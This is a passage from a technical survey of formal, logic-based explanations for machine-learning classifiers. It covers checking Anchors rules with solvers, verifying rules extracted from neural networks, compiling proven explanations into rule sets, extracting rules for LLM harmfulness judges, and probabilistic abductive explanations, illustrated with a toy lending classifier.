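| Logistic regression | 7.81% | 9.38% | 7.86% |
| Neural network | 0.52% | 1.07% | 3.61% |

Siala and colleagues suggest that anchors are better for models that predict better. Test accuracy on the lending data doesn't support this. Logistic regression had the most conflicts but almost the highest test accuracy (83.5%), and the neural network had the fewest conflicts but the lowest test accuracy (82.5%).

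Most of the rules can be wrong even when few pairs of them conflict. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, there were 333 anchors and 87 conflicting pairs. These pairs can involve at most 174 anchors, so at least 159 anchors had no conflict. Yet on the same data, Ignatiev and colleagues found exceptions to 99.4% of the anchors for their own boosted trees. Two rules with many conditions seldom fit the same input, so a rule can easily be wrong without conflicting with any other. Comparing rules needs no access to the model, but it misses many of the errors that a solver would find.

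### What Anchors promises

One reply to these results is that Ribeiro and colleagues offer only "high-probability guarantees" for Anchors, and put the word "sufficient" in quotation marks in their abstract. An anchor with 95% precision can have exceptions, so finding a single unlikely one doesn't contradict the guarantee. Many of the exceptions may also be impossible inputs, since Yu and colleagues found that far more anchors are sufficient among the inputs that satisfy their mined rules.

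Ribeiro and colleagues, who designed Anchors, also tested it with people. They report that users who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than users who saw linear explanations or no explanation.

But the original paper also defines an anchor more strongly, as a rule for which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes this definition and argues that such a rule should pass a solver's check. An applicant who reads "approved because income is high" will probably also understand it in this stronger sense, since the rule includes neither the threshold nor the distribution.

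The difference in distributions doesn't explain all the poor results. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors on decision trees with the default threshold, first with samples based on the data and then, for a fairer comparison, with uniform samples. The paper reports that in both settings Anchors failed to give precise and short explanations. The Anchors rules often included features that the tree hadn't tested on the input's path, although the conditions on that path are enough to guarantee the prediction.

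The guarantee also depends on the quality of the sample. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that the training data may not be available once a model is in use, may not represent the inputs well, or may be out of date. If the lender starts to advertise to high earners with large debts, a rule that was right 97% of the time can be right much less often, even though the model hasn't changed.

The refutations therefore show that most of these anchors aren't abductive explanations, but they don't show that Anchors failed to meet its precision threshold. An anchor, together with its precision, can be used to describe how the model usually treats people like those in the data, but not to justify a decision to the applicant with high income, high debt and a short history, because that applicant is the exception to the rule.

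### Rules about a whole network

Anchors explains one prediction at a time, but rules extracted from a neural network usually describe the network as a whole. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, analysed how hard it is to check such rules. A rule here has the form "if the input satisfies φ, the output satisfies ψ". Wurm distinguishes several types:

- *Propositional* rules put limits on single features, such as "salary is above 50,000".
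- *Oblique* rules put limits on weighted sums of features, such as "income minus debt is above 20,000".
- *M-of-N* rules require that at least, at most or exactly a given number of conditions hold. "If at least two of the three features are favourable, approve" is one.
- *Monotonicity* rules compare two inputs, for example "raising the income never turns an approval into a denial".

For networks of ReLU neurons, checking a rule is co-NP-complete for all four types. This means it is exactly as hard as proving that no values satisfy an arbitrary logical formula.

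Wurm shows that checking a rule is at least that hard by turning a formula into a network. The formula is true if all its clauses are true. The network has one neuron per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true, and a final neuron that computes ReLU(sum − (q − 1)), where sum is the total of the clause neurons' outputs and q is the number of clauses. With three clauses, the final output reaches 1 only if all three clause neurons output 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when no values satisfy the formula. A fast method for checking rules would also quickly determine whether a formula can be satisfied.

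To show that checking a rule is no harder, Wurm describes evidence that makes a false rule quick to refute. The evidence lists which neurons are active for some exception to the rule and which of the rule's conditions that exception meets. Fixing these choices turns every ReLU into a linear equation, so a program can confirm in polynomial time that such an exception exists.

A monotonicity rule concerns pairs of inputs, so Wurm places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network with twice as many inputs. The rule can then be checked as an oblique rule on the combined network.

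The worst-case complexity is the same for the rule types that Wurm considers for Boolean networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

### Consistent and exhaustive rules

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules is *consistent*, meaning that at least one network could satisfy all of them, and whether it is *exhaustive*, meaning that the rules allow at most one output for each input.

The rules "if income is high, approve" and "if debt is high, deny" are inconsistent because they give opposite decisions for an applicant with high income and high debt. Each rule is a claim about every input it covers, so no default or tie-break can settle the conflict. The three rules that each approve applicants with a given pair of favourable features are consistent but not exhaustive, as they do not cover the other four applicants. Adding three rules that each deny applicants with a given pair of unfavourable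 features makes the set exhaustive.

Rules that are all true of a network must be consistent, because the network satisfies all of them. An inconsistent set therefore proves that the extraction went wrong. Consistency doesn't prove that the rules are true of the network, however. For example, "If income is high, deny" is consistent on its own, because some classifier could satisfy it, but it is false of the lender's classifier.

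Deciding whether a set of rules is consistent and deciding whether it is exhaustive are both co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. Both questions are trivial for monotonicity rules, which are always consistent and never exhaustive because a network that gives every input the same output obeys all of them.

Wurm also proves that if a ReLU network obeys a consistent and exhaustive set of rules of the first three types, its output must be constant. If the output varied, it would change steadily over some small region of inputs where the same rules apply. One could then shift the outputs slightly within this region and get a different network that still obeys every rule, so the rules wouldn't be exhaustive. A finite list of such rules therefore can't replace a network's numerical outputs unless they are constant. The argument applies only to outputs that change gradually, so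 it doesn't rule out an exhaustive set of rules about classes, such as the lender's six rules.

### Rules about the neurons inside a network

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify rules extracted from neural networks. But the program Prophecy extracts rules from networks and passes them to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version in *Prophecy* and date the method to 2019.

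Prophecy's conditions concern neurons instead of input features. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a data set and record the neurons of one layer, either as numbers or simply as on or off.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the network's output from these records.
3. Turn every path that ends in a single class into a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, the network predicts class 1".
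4. For a given class, pick the rule that covers the most training inputs. Find the lowest and highest value of every input feature and every neuron in the layer among those inputs.
5. For each other class, ask Marabou whether any input within these ranges gets a higher score for that class.

If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the ranges. It first fixes the layer's neurons at their values for one training input, and then fixes the input as well. The last step always succeeds, but it proves only how the network classifies that one input.

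Even when the proof succeeds at the first attempt, it covers fewer inputs than the rule does. Every input within the ranges satisfies the rule's conditions, but inputs with feature values outside the ranges can satisfy them too, and the proof doesn't rule out exceptions among those.

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate Prophecy on a small network that recognises handwritten digits:

| | Rule for the digit 5 | Rule for the digit 2 |
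|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last layer, 10 neurons | Layer before it, 32 neurons |
| Training images covered | 4,332 | 917 |
| Precision on held-out images | 100% | 94.7% |
| Result from Marabou | Proven in 15 seconds | Proven against six of the nine other digits, after 20 minutes |

The proven rule may be close to a tautology. It applies to a layer that has one neuron per digit and appears to hold the network's final scores. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the other nine neurons, and eight of those limits are below 2,202.6. It therefore does little more than require the digit 5 to have the highest score, and Marabou only has to exclude the digit 9. The rule for the digit 2 reveals more about how the network works, but Marabou timed out on three of the digits.

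Gopinath and colleagues also use these rules to explain single predictions. They look for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the neuron pattern, which guarantees the class if the rule holds. This set may contain more pixels than an abductive explanation, which only has to guarantee the class.

For much larger models, researchers tested rules on held-out data. They extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict whether it would correctly identify a picture of a car or truck. Two of these rules had no exceptions among the training images. On held-out images, the rule predicting a correct answer was right for 67% of the images it applied to, and the rule predicting a wrong answer was right for 36%.

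Prophecy contradicts Wurm's remark, and so do the checks of Anchors if rules about single predictions count. However, Prophecy's proofs cover limited ranges and conditions on inner neurons, while Wurm analysed rules that start from the input and hold everywhere.

### When proof is out of reach

If a model is too large for a solver, a random sample can still limit how often a rule is wrong. One fixes the feature values in the rule, draws the other values at random, and runs the model on each result. Every input drawn this way is covered by the rule, so none of the queries are wasted. If the rule is wrong about a share p of these inputs, the chance of seeing no exception in n independent draws is

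> (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule is wrong about a fraction p of the inputs it covers, the chance of finding no exception in n independent random draws from those inputs falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 draws without an exception give 95% confidence that the rule is wrong about at most 0.1% of the inputs it covers. The limit is 1% after 300 draws and 0.01% after 30,000. More draws lower the limit, but they prove the rule only if they cover every input.

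The limit also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. Suppose that one in 2,000 of the lender's high-income applicants is an exception to "if income is high, approve", because of high debt and a short history. A sample of 3,000 high-income applicants has a 22% chance of containing no exceptions. The limit of 0.1% would be correct for these applicants. But if debt and history were drawn uniformly, a quarter of the inputs would be exceptions, and the first few draws would probably reveal one.

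Narodytska and colleagues note that random sampling can replace model counting for measuring a rule's precision over the whole feature space, and that it does so efficiently, to any chosen tolerance. They needed a counting program because they also wanted to restrict the inputs, for example to those near the original input. If few random inputs meet such a restriction, a sampling program has to discard almost everything it draws.

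The inputs for the test must be new, because a rule that a program chose for its perfect record on a sample will have no exceptions in that sample. Testing many rules at once also weakens the conclusion. If 100 rules are each wrong about 0.1% of the inputs they cover, about five will show no exception in 3,000 draws. Being 95% confident about all 100 together requires about 7,600 draws for each rule.

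## Can rule sets be built from formal explanations?

A program can build a rule set from rules that are already proven, instead of extracting rules and then checking them. It computes abductive explanations for many predictions and writes each one as a rule. Every rule then matches the model's prediction on all the inputs it covers, so rules for different classes never cover the same input.

The lender's classifier has six such rules. Any two favourable features guarantee approval, and any two unfavourable features guarantee denial. Together they cover all eight applicants, so the set needs no default or tie-break. For larger models, it is hard to cover every input with a set short enough to read.

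### Replacing the paths of a decision tree

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, start with decision trees, because their explanations take little time to compute. The procedure is short:

1. Take a path of the tree.
2. Find a minimal set of the path's features whose conditions still guarantee the prediction.
3. Write these conditions as a rule.
4. Do the same for every other path, then delete duplicate rules.

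The six paths in the lender's debt-first tree contain 16 conditions, four of which are unnecessary. The procedure removes those four and produces the six rules above, which have 12 conditions in total.

The new rules always make the same predictions as the tree. Every input meets all the conditions on its path, so it also meets the shorter list drawn from that path, and at least one proven rule fires. That rule is an abductive explanation, so nobody has to run a program to explain a decision. However, several rules for the same class can fire together, as all three approving rules do for an applicant with every favourable feature. A reader also has to search the set for a matching rule instead of following one path.

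Huang and Marques-Silva apply the procedure to the published meningitis tree discussed earlier. Its 13 paths become 12 rules, because two paths shrink to the same rule, "if the patient has petechiae, predict the disease". They report that the number of conditions falls from 75 to 44, a reduction of more than 40%. The paths they list contain only 70 conditions, which would make the reduction 37%.

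They also converted trees for 44 data sets, with at most nine tests per path. On average, 74 paths with 566 conditions became 66 rules with 423 conditions. The savings varied widely:

| Data set | Paths in the tree | Conditions in the paths | Rules | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 76 | 639 | 43 | 212 |
| Connect-4 (game positions) | 345 | 3,021 | 259 | 1,915 |
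| Letter recognition | 250 | 2,122 | 229 | 1,514 |
| Handwritten digits | 177 | 1,433 | 177 | 1,367 |

No conversion took longer than 1.6 seconds. Each rule explains the decisions it covers, but a set of 259 rules is too long to read as a description of the whole classifier.

The procedure keeps only one explanation per path, although a path can have exponentially many. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest letting users choose which one to keep. They also propose, as future work, preferring explanations that match rules already in the set, which would make the set smaller.

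Accepting explanations that are only probably correct would shorten the rules further, but Huang and Marques-Silva show that the resulting rules can conflict. For the lender, "if income is high, approve" and "if debt is high, deny" each have a precision of 75% but, as shown earlier, they conflict. In Huang and Marques-Silva's own example, one rule is exact and the other is right for 15 of the 16 inputs it covers. The single exception is the only input to which both rules apply. Huang and Marques-Silva recommend keeping the tree in such cases and attaching the approximate explanations to its leaves, so that the tree still determines the predicted class.

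### Compiling boosted trees into rules

In a boosted tree model, no single path determines the prediction. In *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) use a solver to explain the model's predictions, then build a rule set from the explanations.

Rules that fix exact values would cover few inputs, so Yu and colleagues use the thresholds that the trees themselves test. In their example, a model that classifies iris flowers, the trees compare petal length with 2.60, 4.75 and 4.95 cm, so a length of 3.9 cm meets three conditions: at least 2.60, below 4.75 and below 4.95. The deletion algorithm tests each condition separately rather than each feature. It can therefore drop a tight bound and keep a looser one, or drop one end of a range entirely. For a flower with petals 3.9 cm long and 1.1 cm wide, it finds this rule:

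> if petal length is at least 2.60 and below 4.95, and petal width is below 1.75, predict versicolor

An earlier method, which kept the narrowest interval between thresholds, would have required a length below 4.75 and a width below 1.45. The wider ranges are safe because versicolor scores 0.61 anywhere within them, while the next-highest class, virginica, scores at most 0.45.

The program builds a rule set by picking an input that no rule covers yet, computing a rule for it, and repeating until the rules cover a chosen set of inputs. This is a covering algorithm like CN2, but it uses a solver to prove each rule instead of scoring the rule on examples.

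If the chosen inputs are the whole feature space, the rule set computes the same function as the boosted trees. The trees test a finite number of thresholds, so a finite number of rules is always enough. But this took so much computation that Yu and colleagues managed it for only six small data sets:

| Data set | Accuracy of the complete rule set | Accuracy of CN2 | Conditions in the complete rule set | Conditions in CN2's rules |
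|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 100% | 100% | 3,120 | 21 |
| Hayes-Roth | 84.4% | 62.5% | 76 | 116 |
| Iris | 96.0% | 92.7% | 214 | 27 |
| New thyroid | 96.7% | 93.0% | 3,614 | 37 |
| Orbit | 99.7% | 99.5% | 730 | 13 |
| Zoo | 96.0% | 89.1% | 1,422 | 41 |

On the cardiotocography data, CN2 classified every test record correctly with 21 conditions. The complete rule set needed about 150 times as many conditions to do the same, presumably because it also had to describe how the model treats combinations that the records don't contain. Individual explanations averaged three to seven conditions.

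For larger data sets, Yu and colleagues build rules that cover only the training records. Each rule is still true of the model over the whole feature space, and no two rules conflict. But a new input may not match any rule, and then a default has to classify it.

### How a smaller rule set loses its guarantee

Shrinking a set of proven rules can go wrong, as the lender's three approving rules show. As before, suppose the sample lacks applicants 100 and 101, who both have high income and high debt.

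To reduce the number of rules, a program can look for the smallest selection that covers the sampled approvals, 111, 110 and 011. It keeps "high income and low debt" and "low debt and long history", and drops "high income and long history". Both remaining rules are proven, but neither covers 101, an applicant κ approves. With "deny" as the default, the rule set therefore denies this applicant. Covering every approval requires all three rules, because 110, 101 and 011 each have exactly one abductive explanation, and each has a different one.

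To get shorter rules, a program can instead delete conditions as long as the sample contains no exceptions to the shortened rule. "High income and low debt, approve" then shrinks to "high income, approve", which is wrong for 100. Merging rules can produce the same error. "High income and low debt" and "high income and long history" share one condition, and a program that keeps only that condition again approves everybody with a high income.

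| Change to the approving rules | Are they all still true? | Do they still cover every approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop "high income and long history" | Yes | No, they miss 101 |
| Shorten "high income and low debt" to "high income" | No, it is wrong about 100 | Yes |
| Merge the two rules that require high income into "high income" | No, it is wrong about 100 | Yes |

Keeping every rule avoids both errors, but the number of rules can become very large. If the lender used 15 yes/no features and approved applicants with at least eight favourable ones, the set would need 6,435 rules for approvals alone. That is the number of ways to choose eight features from 15, and each choice needs its own rule because an applicant with exactly those eight favourable features has only one explanation. A single test of the kind TREPAN uses, "at least eight of these 15", describes the same classifier.

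A lender can at least detect a gap if the set also contains proven rules for denials. No proven rule fires on 101, so the lender knows that the rules don't cover the case and can run the original classifier. A default hides the gap by giving an answer anyway.

### Accuracy and size compared with other rule learners

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing their rule sets. To select rules, they solved an optimisation problem that minimised the total number of conditions while still covering every training record. To shorten a rule, they used a solver that weighed the number of conditions against errors on the training data. The shortening step does not check whether the rule still holds for the model, so a shortened rule has no proof unless someone checks it again.

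They tested the methods on 59 data sets, each split in five ways, with a limit of one hour per run. RIPPER in the table is another covering algorithm, which here learned rules for one class only:

| Method | Average accuracy | Conditions in the rule set | Conditions needed to explain a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 77.3% | – | – |
| All proven rules | 54.0–57.5% | 621 | 241 |
| Selected proven rules | 54.0–57.5% | 584 | 234 |
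| Selected and shortened rules | 57.5% | 158 | 25 |
| CN2 | 48.0% | 700 | 82 |
| RIPPER | 44.8% | 38 | 29 |

The proven rules were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the boosted trees they describe. A proven rule always gives the model's own prediction, so the rule set can differ from the model only where no rule fires. On average, at least a fifth of the test records must therefore have matched no rule. This is probably also why a single prediction takes up to 241 conditions to explain, since explaining a default prediction means showing that no rule fires.

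Shortening the rules removed about two thirds of the conditions, and the shortened and selected rules were the most accurate rule set in the study. A shorter rule covers more inputs, which can include some that no rule covered before. However, the rules in this most accurate set may not always match the model's predictions.

The averages overstate the new method's advantage over CN2. Yu and colleagues counted a run that exceeded the time limit as 0% accurate, and CN2 finished only 235 of its 295 runs. It must have averaged about 60% on the runs it finished, although those may have been the easier ones. Yu and colleagues also counted a record as misclassified whenever a rule for the wrong class covered it, which ignores CN2's own way of settling conflicts between rules.

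Computing time also limits how many rules can be proven. Hu and colleagues report that solver-based explanations of tree ensembles often fail to scale to deeper or more numerous trees. Yu and colleagues' method can be stopped at any time and returns the rules it has proven so far, but stopping earlier leaves more gaps in their coverage.

### Widening a rule by optimisation

Making each rule as wide as the model allows can close gaps without giving up the proofs. An earlier method widened exact values into ranges in small steps, calling the solver after each one. This takes many calls, but larger steps can overshoot and leave the range too narrow.

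Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the repeated steps with an optimisation problem. Their first method, Onestep, calculates each end of a range in a single step. It works for neural networks with ReLU neurons and for linear support vector machines, which classify an input by whether a weighted sum of its features is above a threshold.

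Widening one feature can leave no room for the others. Suppose another lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20,000. For an applicant with an income of 60,000 and a debt of 10,000, neither value is sufficient alone. If the program widens income first, it finds that any income from 30,000 upwards is safe with a debt of 10,000, but then the debt can't rise at all. If it stops at an income of 45,000, the debt can go up to 25,000:

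- "Income of at least 30,000 and debt of at most 10,000, approve"
- "Income of at least 45,000 and debt of at most 25,000, approve"

Both rules are true, but if incomes range from 0 to 100,000 and debts from 0 to 50,000, the second covers almost twice as much of the feature space. Rocha Filho and colleagues designed a second method, Twostep, to restrain the early expansions in this way. On 12 data sets, it covered up to 72.6% more instances than Onestep but took 55.65% more computation time.

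These methods explain single predictions, so building a rule set from them also requires a procedure for choosing which predictions to explain. For this second lender, no finite set of such rules can be complete. Each rule gives separate ranges for income and debt, so it covers a rectangle, but the boundary between approval and denial is a diagonal line. Any finite number of rectangles below that line will miss some approved applicants.

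### Filtering the paths of a forest

Other methods use logic to simplify rules without proving that the result matches the model. OptExplain, which Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021) presented in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, starts with the paths of a random forest. As long as every path stays in the set with its votes, the rules reproduce the forest exactly, because each input fires one rule per tree. For a forest trained on diabetes data, the paths contained 65,247 conditions, and OptExplain reduces this number in five steps:

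1. Remove conditions that do little to separate the classes.
2. Combine conditions on the same feature, which removes the locally redundant ones.
3. Remove rules from leaves with mixed classes or from inaccurate trees.
4. Group the remaining rules by how their votes are divided among the classes.
5. Keep only the rules in each group that cover the most training examples.

Zhang and colleagues state that only the second step preserves logical equivalence. The other steps depend on settings such as how many rules to keep. OptExplain chooses these settings by particle swarm optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts many candidates towards the best ones found so far. It scores them by the size of the rule set and by how often the rules agree with the forest on the test inputs. Agreement could be lower on other inputs, since the search selects settings that do well on the test inputs. In the journal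 version, *Extracting optimal explanations for ensemble trees via automated reasoning* (2023), Zhang and colleagues accurately describe OptExplain as a surrogate model.

### Learning rules from explanations of graph data

Rules can also lose the guarantee when each one starts from an abductive explanation. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) studies the simple graph convolution network (SGC), a model that classifies the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. An SGC predicts a paper's topic from a weighted sum of the words in that paper and in papers up to a few links away.

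Because the score is a sum, a program can use the same worst-case argument as for the lender's single neuron to find explanations. It checks whether the model would still predict the same topic if every word that supports that topic, except those in the explanation, were deleted. If so, deleting any words outside the explanation can't change the prediction, but adding new words might, because the check considers only words already in the text.

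Cavalcante and Rocha then turn these explanations into general rules:

1. For each paper, record which words appear in its explanation and how many links away they occur, but not in which paper.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the SGC's output from these records.
3. Write each path of the tree as a rule.

They compared the rules with those from LogicXGNN, another method that extracts rules from graph networks:

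| Data set | Fidelity | Number of rules | Fidelity of LogicXGNN | Number of LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial graph) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The rules agree with the model more often than LogicXGNN's on all three citation networks, and there are far fewer of them. But the proofs apply only to the explanations of individual papers. Cavalcante and Rocha say the global rules "carry no explicit sufficiency certificate". The decision tree in step 2 learns from examples, so its paths can have exceptions, like any other learned rule. On Cora, half of the explanations need at least 32 words, while the average rule has eight conditions.

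The rules also can't classify a paper from its words alone, because their conditions refer to the paper's explanation, which a program can compute only after the SGC has made its prediction. For the lender, the corresponding rule would be "if the explanation includes high income, approve". This rule is never wrong, because high income appears only in explanations of approvals. But "if income is high, approve" is wrong about applicant 100, whose explanation consists of high debt and a short history. The explanations already contain information about the prediction, which may account for part of the rules' high fidelity.

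### Rules for language models that act as judges

Formal explanation needs a fixed list of features and a model that a solver can handle. Neither is available for a large language model that judges whether a text is harmful. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) nevertheless take a similar approach, combining explanations of single judgements into general rules.

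The first program, CLoVE, prompts a second language model for arguments for and against a judgement. It uses LIME to find the words that influenced the judgement, and a language model checks whether those words support each argument. For a prompt about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, the explanation might be "harmful because of a request to make weapons, despite the video game context".

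The second program, GloVE, groups similar arguments and asks a language model for a common label. Another program, FactReasoner, then estimates how likely the label is to follow from each argument. GloVE merges the arguments that pass a chosen threshold and repeats the process. The final rules have the form "harmful if the text contains this concept, despite one of these others".

The word "verifiable" in the paper's title therefore covers two checks, and both concern the wording of the explanations:

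- Do the influential words support the argument?
- Does the argument imply the more general label?

Neither check shows that the judge will call every text with that concept harmful. Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the algorithm they describe contains no such test. GloVE can also produce contradictory rules. If the judge calls one prompt about weapons in a video game harmful and another harmless, GloVE can produce a rule for each class, and both rules apply to any text with the two concepts.

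Gajcin and colleagues prove two results about merging concepts. First, merging preserves the links between arguments for and against a judgement. Second, the probability of a merged concept has a lower limit, and this limit falls with each round of merging. With a threshold of 0.9, five rounds multiply the limit by 0.59. The formula for the limit also adds up the probabilities of all the original concepts. This sum can exceed 1 when concepts occur together, so the limit can't hold in general without a further assumption.

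The rules' measured fidelity is therefore the evidence that they describe the judge. On seven data sets of harmful and harmless texts, fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for the judge Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for LlamaGuard. Leaving out FactReasoner usually lowered fidelity. It fell from 88% to 5% for Granite Guardian on one data set but rose from 56% to 73% for LlamaGuard on another.

Gajcin et al. also asked 18 colleagues to predict the judge's decisions on ten prompts each. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, and those who saw a rival method's rules were right 58% of the time. The difference wasn't significant.

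## What does a proven rule leave unexplained?

Suppose a solver has proven that the lender's classifier approves everyone with high income and low debt. An applicant may still want to know whether other combinations lead to approval and whether the classifier's decisions are justified. Many proven rules are also much longer than this one, and readers can misunderstand even a short rule.

### One prediction, many explanations

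The applicant with three favourable features has three abductive explanations, but one run of the deletion algorithm outputs only one of them. If it outputs "low debt and long history", the applicant may conclude that they would have been refused the loan with a higher debt. This is wrong, because high income and a long history are also enough.

A single explanation can leave out many features that appear in other explanations. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that for a random forest trained on German credit data, the average abductive explanation had 12.3 features, but all 21 features appeared in at least one explanation. For neural networks that tell the digit 0 from the digit 8, a single explanation averaged 28.8 pixels and all the explanations together contained 42.7. The figures for forests may be rough, because on the lending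 data a single explanation averaged 2.2 features and all the explanations together contained only 2.0, which is impossible if both averages cover the same predictions.

One remedy is to summarise all the explanations. The formal feature attribution of a feature is the share of a prediction's abductive explanations that contain it. For the applicant with three favourable features, each feature scores two thirds. If the history is short instead, income and debt score 1 and history scores 0. Computing these scores exactly requires every explanation, and there can be exponentially many. The scores also don't show which features appear together in an explanation. Every feature scores one half whether the explanations are {income, debt} and {history, savings} or {income, history} and {debt, savings}.

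### Choosing an explanation by its coverage

Cooper and Amgoud choose between explanations by discarding one if another sufficient set of values covers all the same possible inputs and at least one more. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, with the constraint that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are both minimal explanations. Their method keeps "woman", because it covers everyone who is pregnant and also women who aren't. It discards "pregnant", even though that explanation is also true.

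Two explanations can also cover exactly the same possible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition keeps only one of them, and it can be either. Suppose the lender's applicants have low debt exactly when they have a long history. "Low debt" and "long history" then each guarantee approval and cover the same people. An applicant who is shown only "low debt" doesn't learn that "long history" explains the approval equally well.

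Cooper and Amgoud's method helps only when constraints link the features. They prove that without constraints, their minimal explanations are the same as the abductive explanations, so the applicant with three favourable features still has three explanations.

Measuring how much each explanation covers can break some of these ties. *The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) bases coverage on the distribution of inputs, if it is known. The lender's three pairs cover equal shares of the feature space. But if 40% of real applicants have high income and low debt, and only 15% have high income and a long history, the first pair covers more. The preferred explanation can therefore change when the applicants change, even if the classifier stays the same.

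If the distribution is unknown and a feature has no upper limit, size may not distinguish between rules. "Income of at least 30,000" and "income of at least 45,000" both cover an infinite range, although the first covers more. Cooper and Amgoud's comparison can still tell them apart, because the first rule covers everything that the second does. Mullins instead recommends rules that set bounds on every unbounded feature. An explanation then has to mention all of these features, including any that the classifier ignores.

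### Where else does the model make the same prediction?

A sufficient condition doesn't show what happens to inputs that fail it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, therefore look for conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient. They score a condition by multiplying two probabilities: that an input that meets the condition gets the target output, and that an input that fails it does not. With equal weight on the lender's eight inputs, the scores for approval are:

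| Condition | Approved if it holds | Denied if it fails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.56 |
| High income and low debt | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| High income, or low debt and long history | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.80 |
| At least two favourable features | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The third condition scores higher than the second even though it has an exception, the applicant with high income, high debt and a short history. A search for the highest score can therefore select a false rule over a proven one. Chen and colleagues also estimate the score from samples, so a high score doesn't prove a rule.

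The exact set of inputs that get a given prediction always scores 1, but Chen and colleagues note that for neural networks this set is usually too complicated to interpret. For the lender, joining the three approving rules with "or" describes this set exactly. Showing every explanation is the most complete way to reveal hidden alternatives, but it is practical only when there are few explanations.

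### Fewer features in exchange for some exceptions

Even a single proven explanation can be too long to use. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that formal explanations are often more than people can mentally process, and suggests as a remedy probabilistic explanations, which allow the prediction to change for a small share of the inputs they cover.

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, start from the following condition on a set of features X:

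> Pr(κ(x) = κ(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) ≥ δ

where x is a random point of the feature space, with all points equally likely, and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. The probability is the precision of the corresponding rule. X is a probabilistic abductive explanation if it meets the condition and no smaller set inside X does. With δ = 1, this is an ordinary abductive explanation. With δ = 0.75, high income alone explains the approval of the applicant with three favourable features.

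For a decision tree, a program can compute the probability exactly by counting the inputs on each path. If income is fixed at "high" in the lender's debt-first tree, three paths remain. Two lead to approval, one with two inputs and the other with one. The third leads to denial and has one input. The probability of approval is therefore 3/4.

The deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal result, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Consider a lender that requires valid identification and asks for the currency of the applicant's income and of the loan, each of which can be dollars, euros or pounds. It approves applicants with valid identification if both currencies are dollars or neither is. Take an approved applicant who has valid identification and uses dollars for both, and set δ = 0.55:

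| Fixed features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Identification, income currency, loan currency | 1 |
| Income currency, loan currency | 1/2 |
| Identification and either currency | 1/3 |
| Identification | 5/9, or about 0.56 |

The algorithm starts with all three features and can't remove any one of them, because every pair falls below the threshold. But valid identification alone meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues call a set *locally minimal* if no single feature can be removed. To confirm that a set is minimal, a program must also check whether several features can be removed at once.

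This rarely mattered in their experiments with decision trees. On every data set, at least 96% of the locally minimal explanations were truly minimal. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanations for five of the data sets:

| Data set | Average path length | No exceptions allowed | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
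| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Spam | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Accepting some exceptions removed two thirds of the features for spam, but very few for letters and soybean diseases. For those two, most of the shortening came from leaving out unnecessary conditions on the path, which does not reduce certainty.

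The 2023 paper extends the method to random forests and binarized neural networks. With a threshold of 0.95, explanations of forests shrank from 21.5 features to 2.9 on radar data and from 12.3 to 3.2 on the German credit data. On an artificial data set where the class depends on whether a count is odd or even, they shrank only from 6.8 to 6.4. Changing any one of the counted features reverses the class, so if one is left out, the two classes are close to equally likely.

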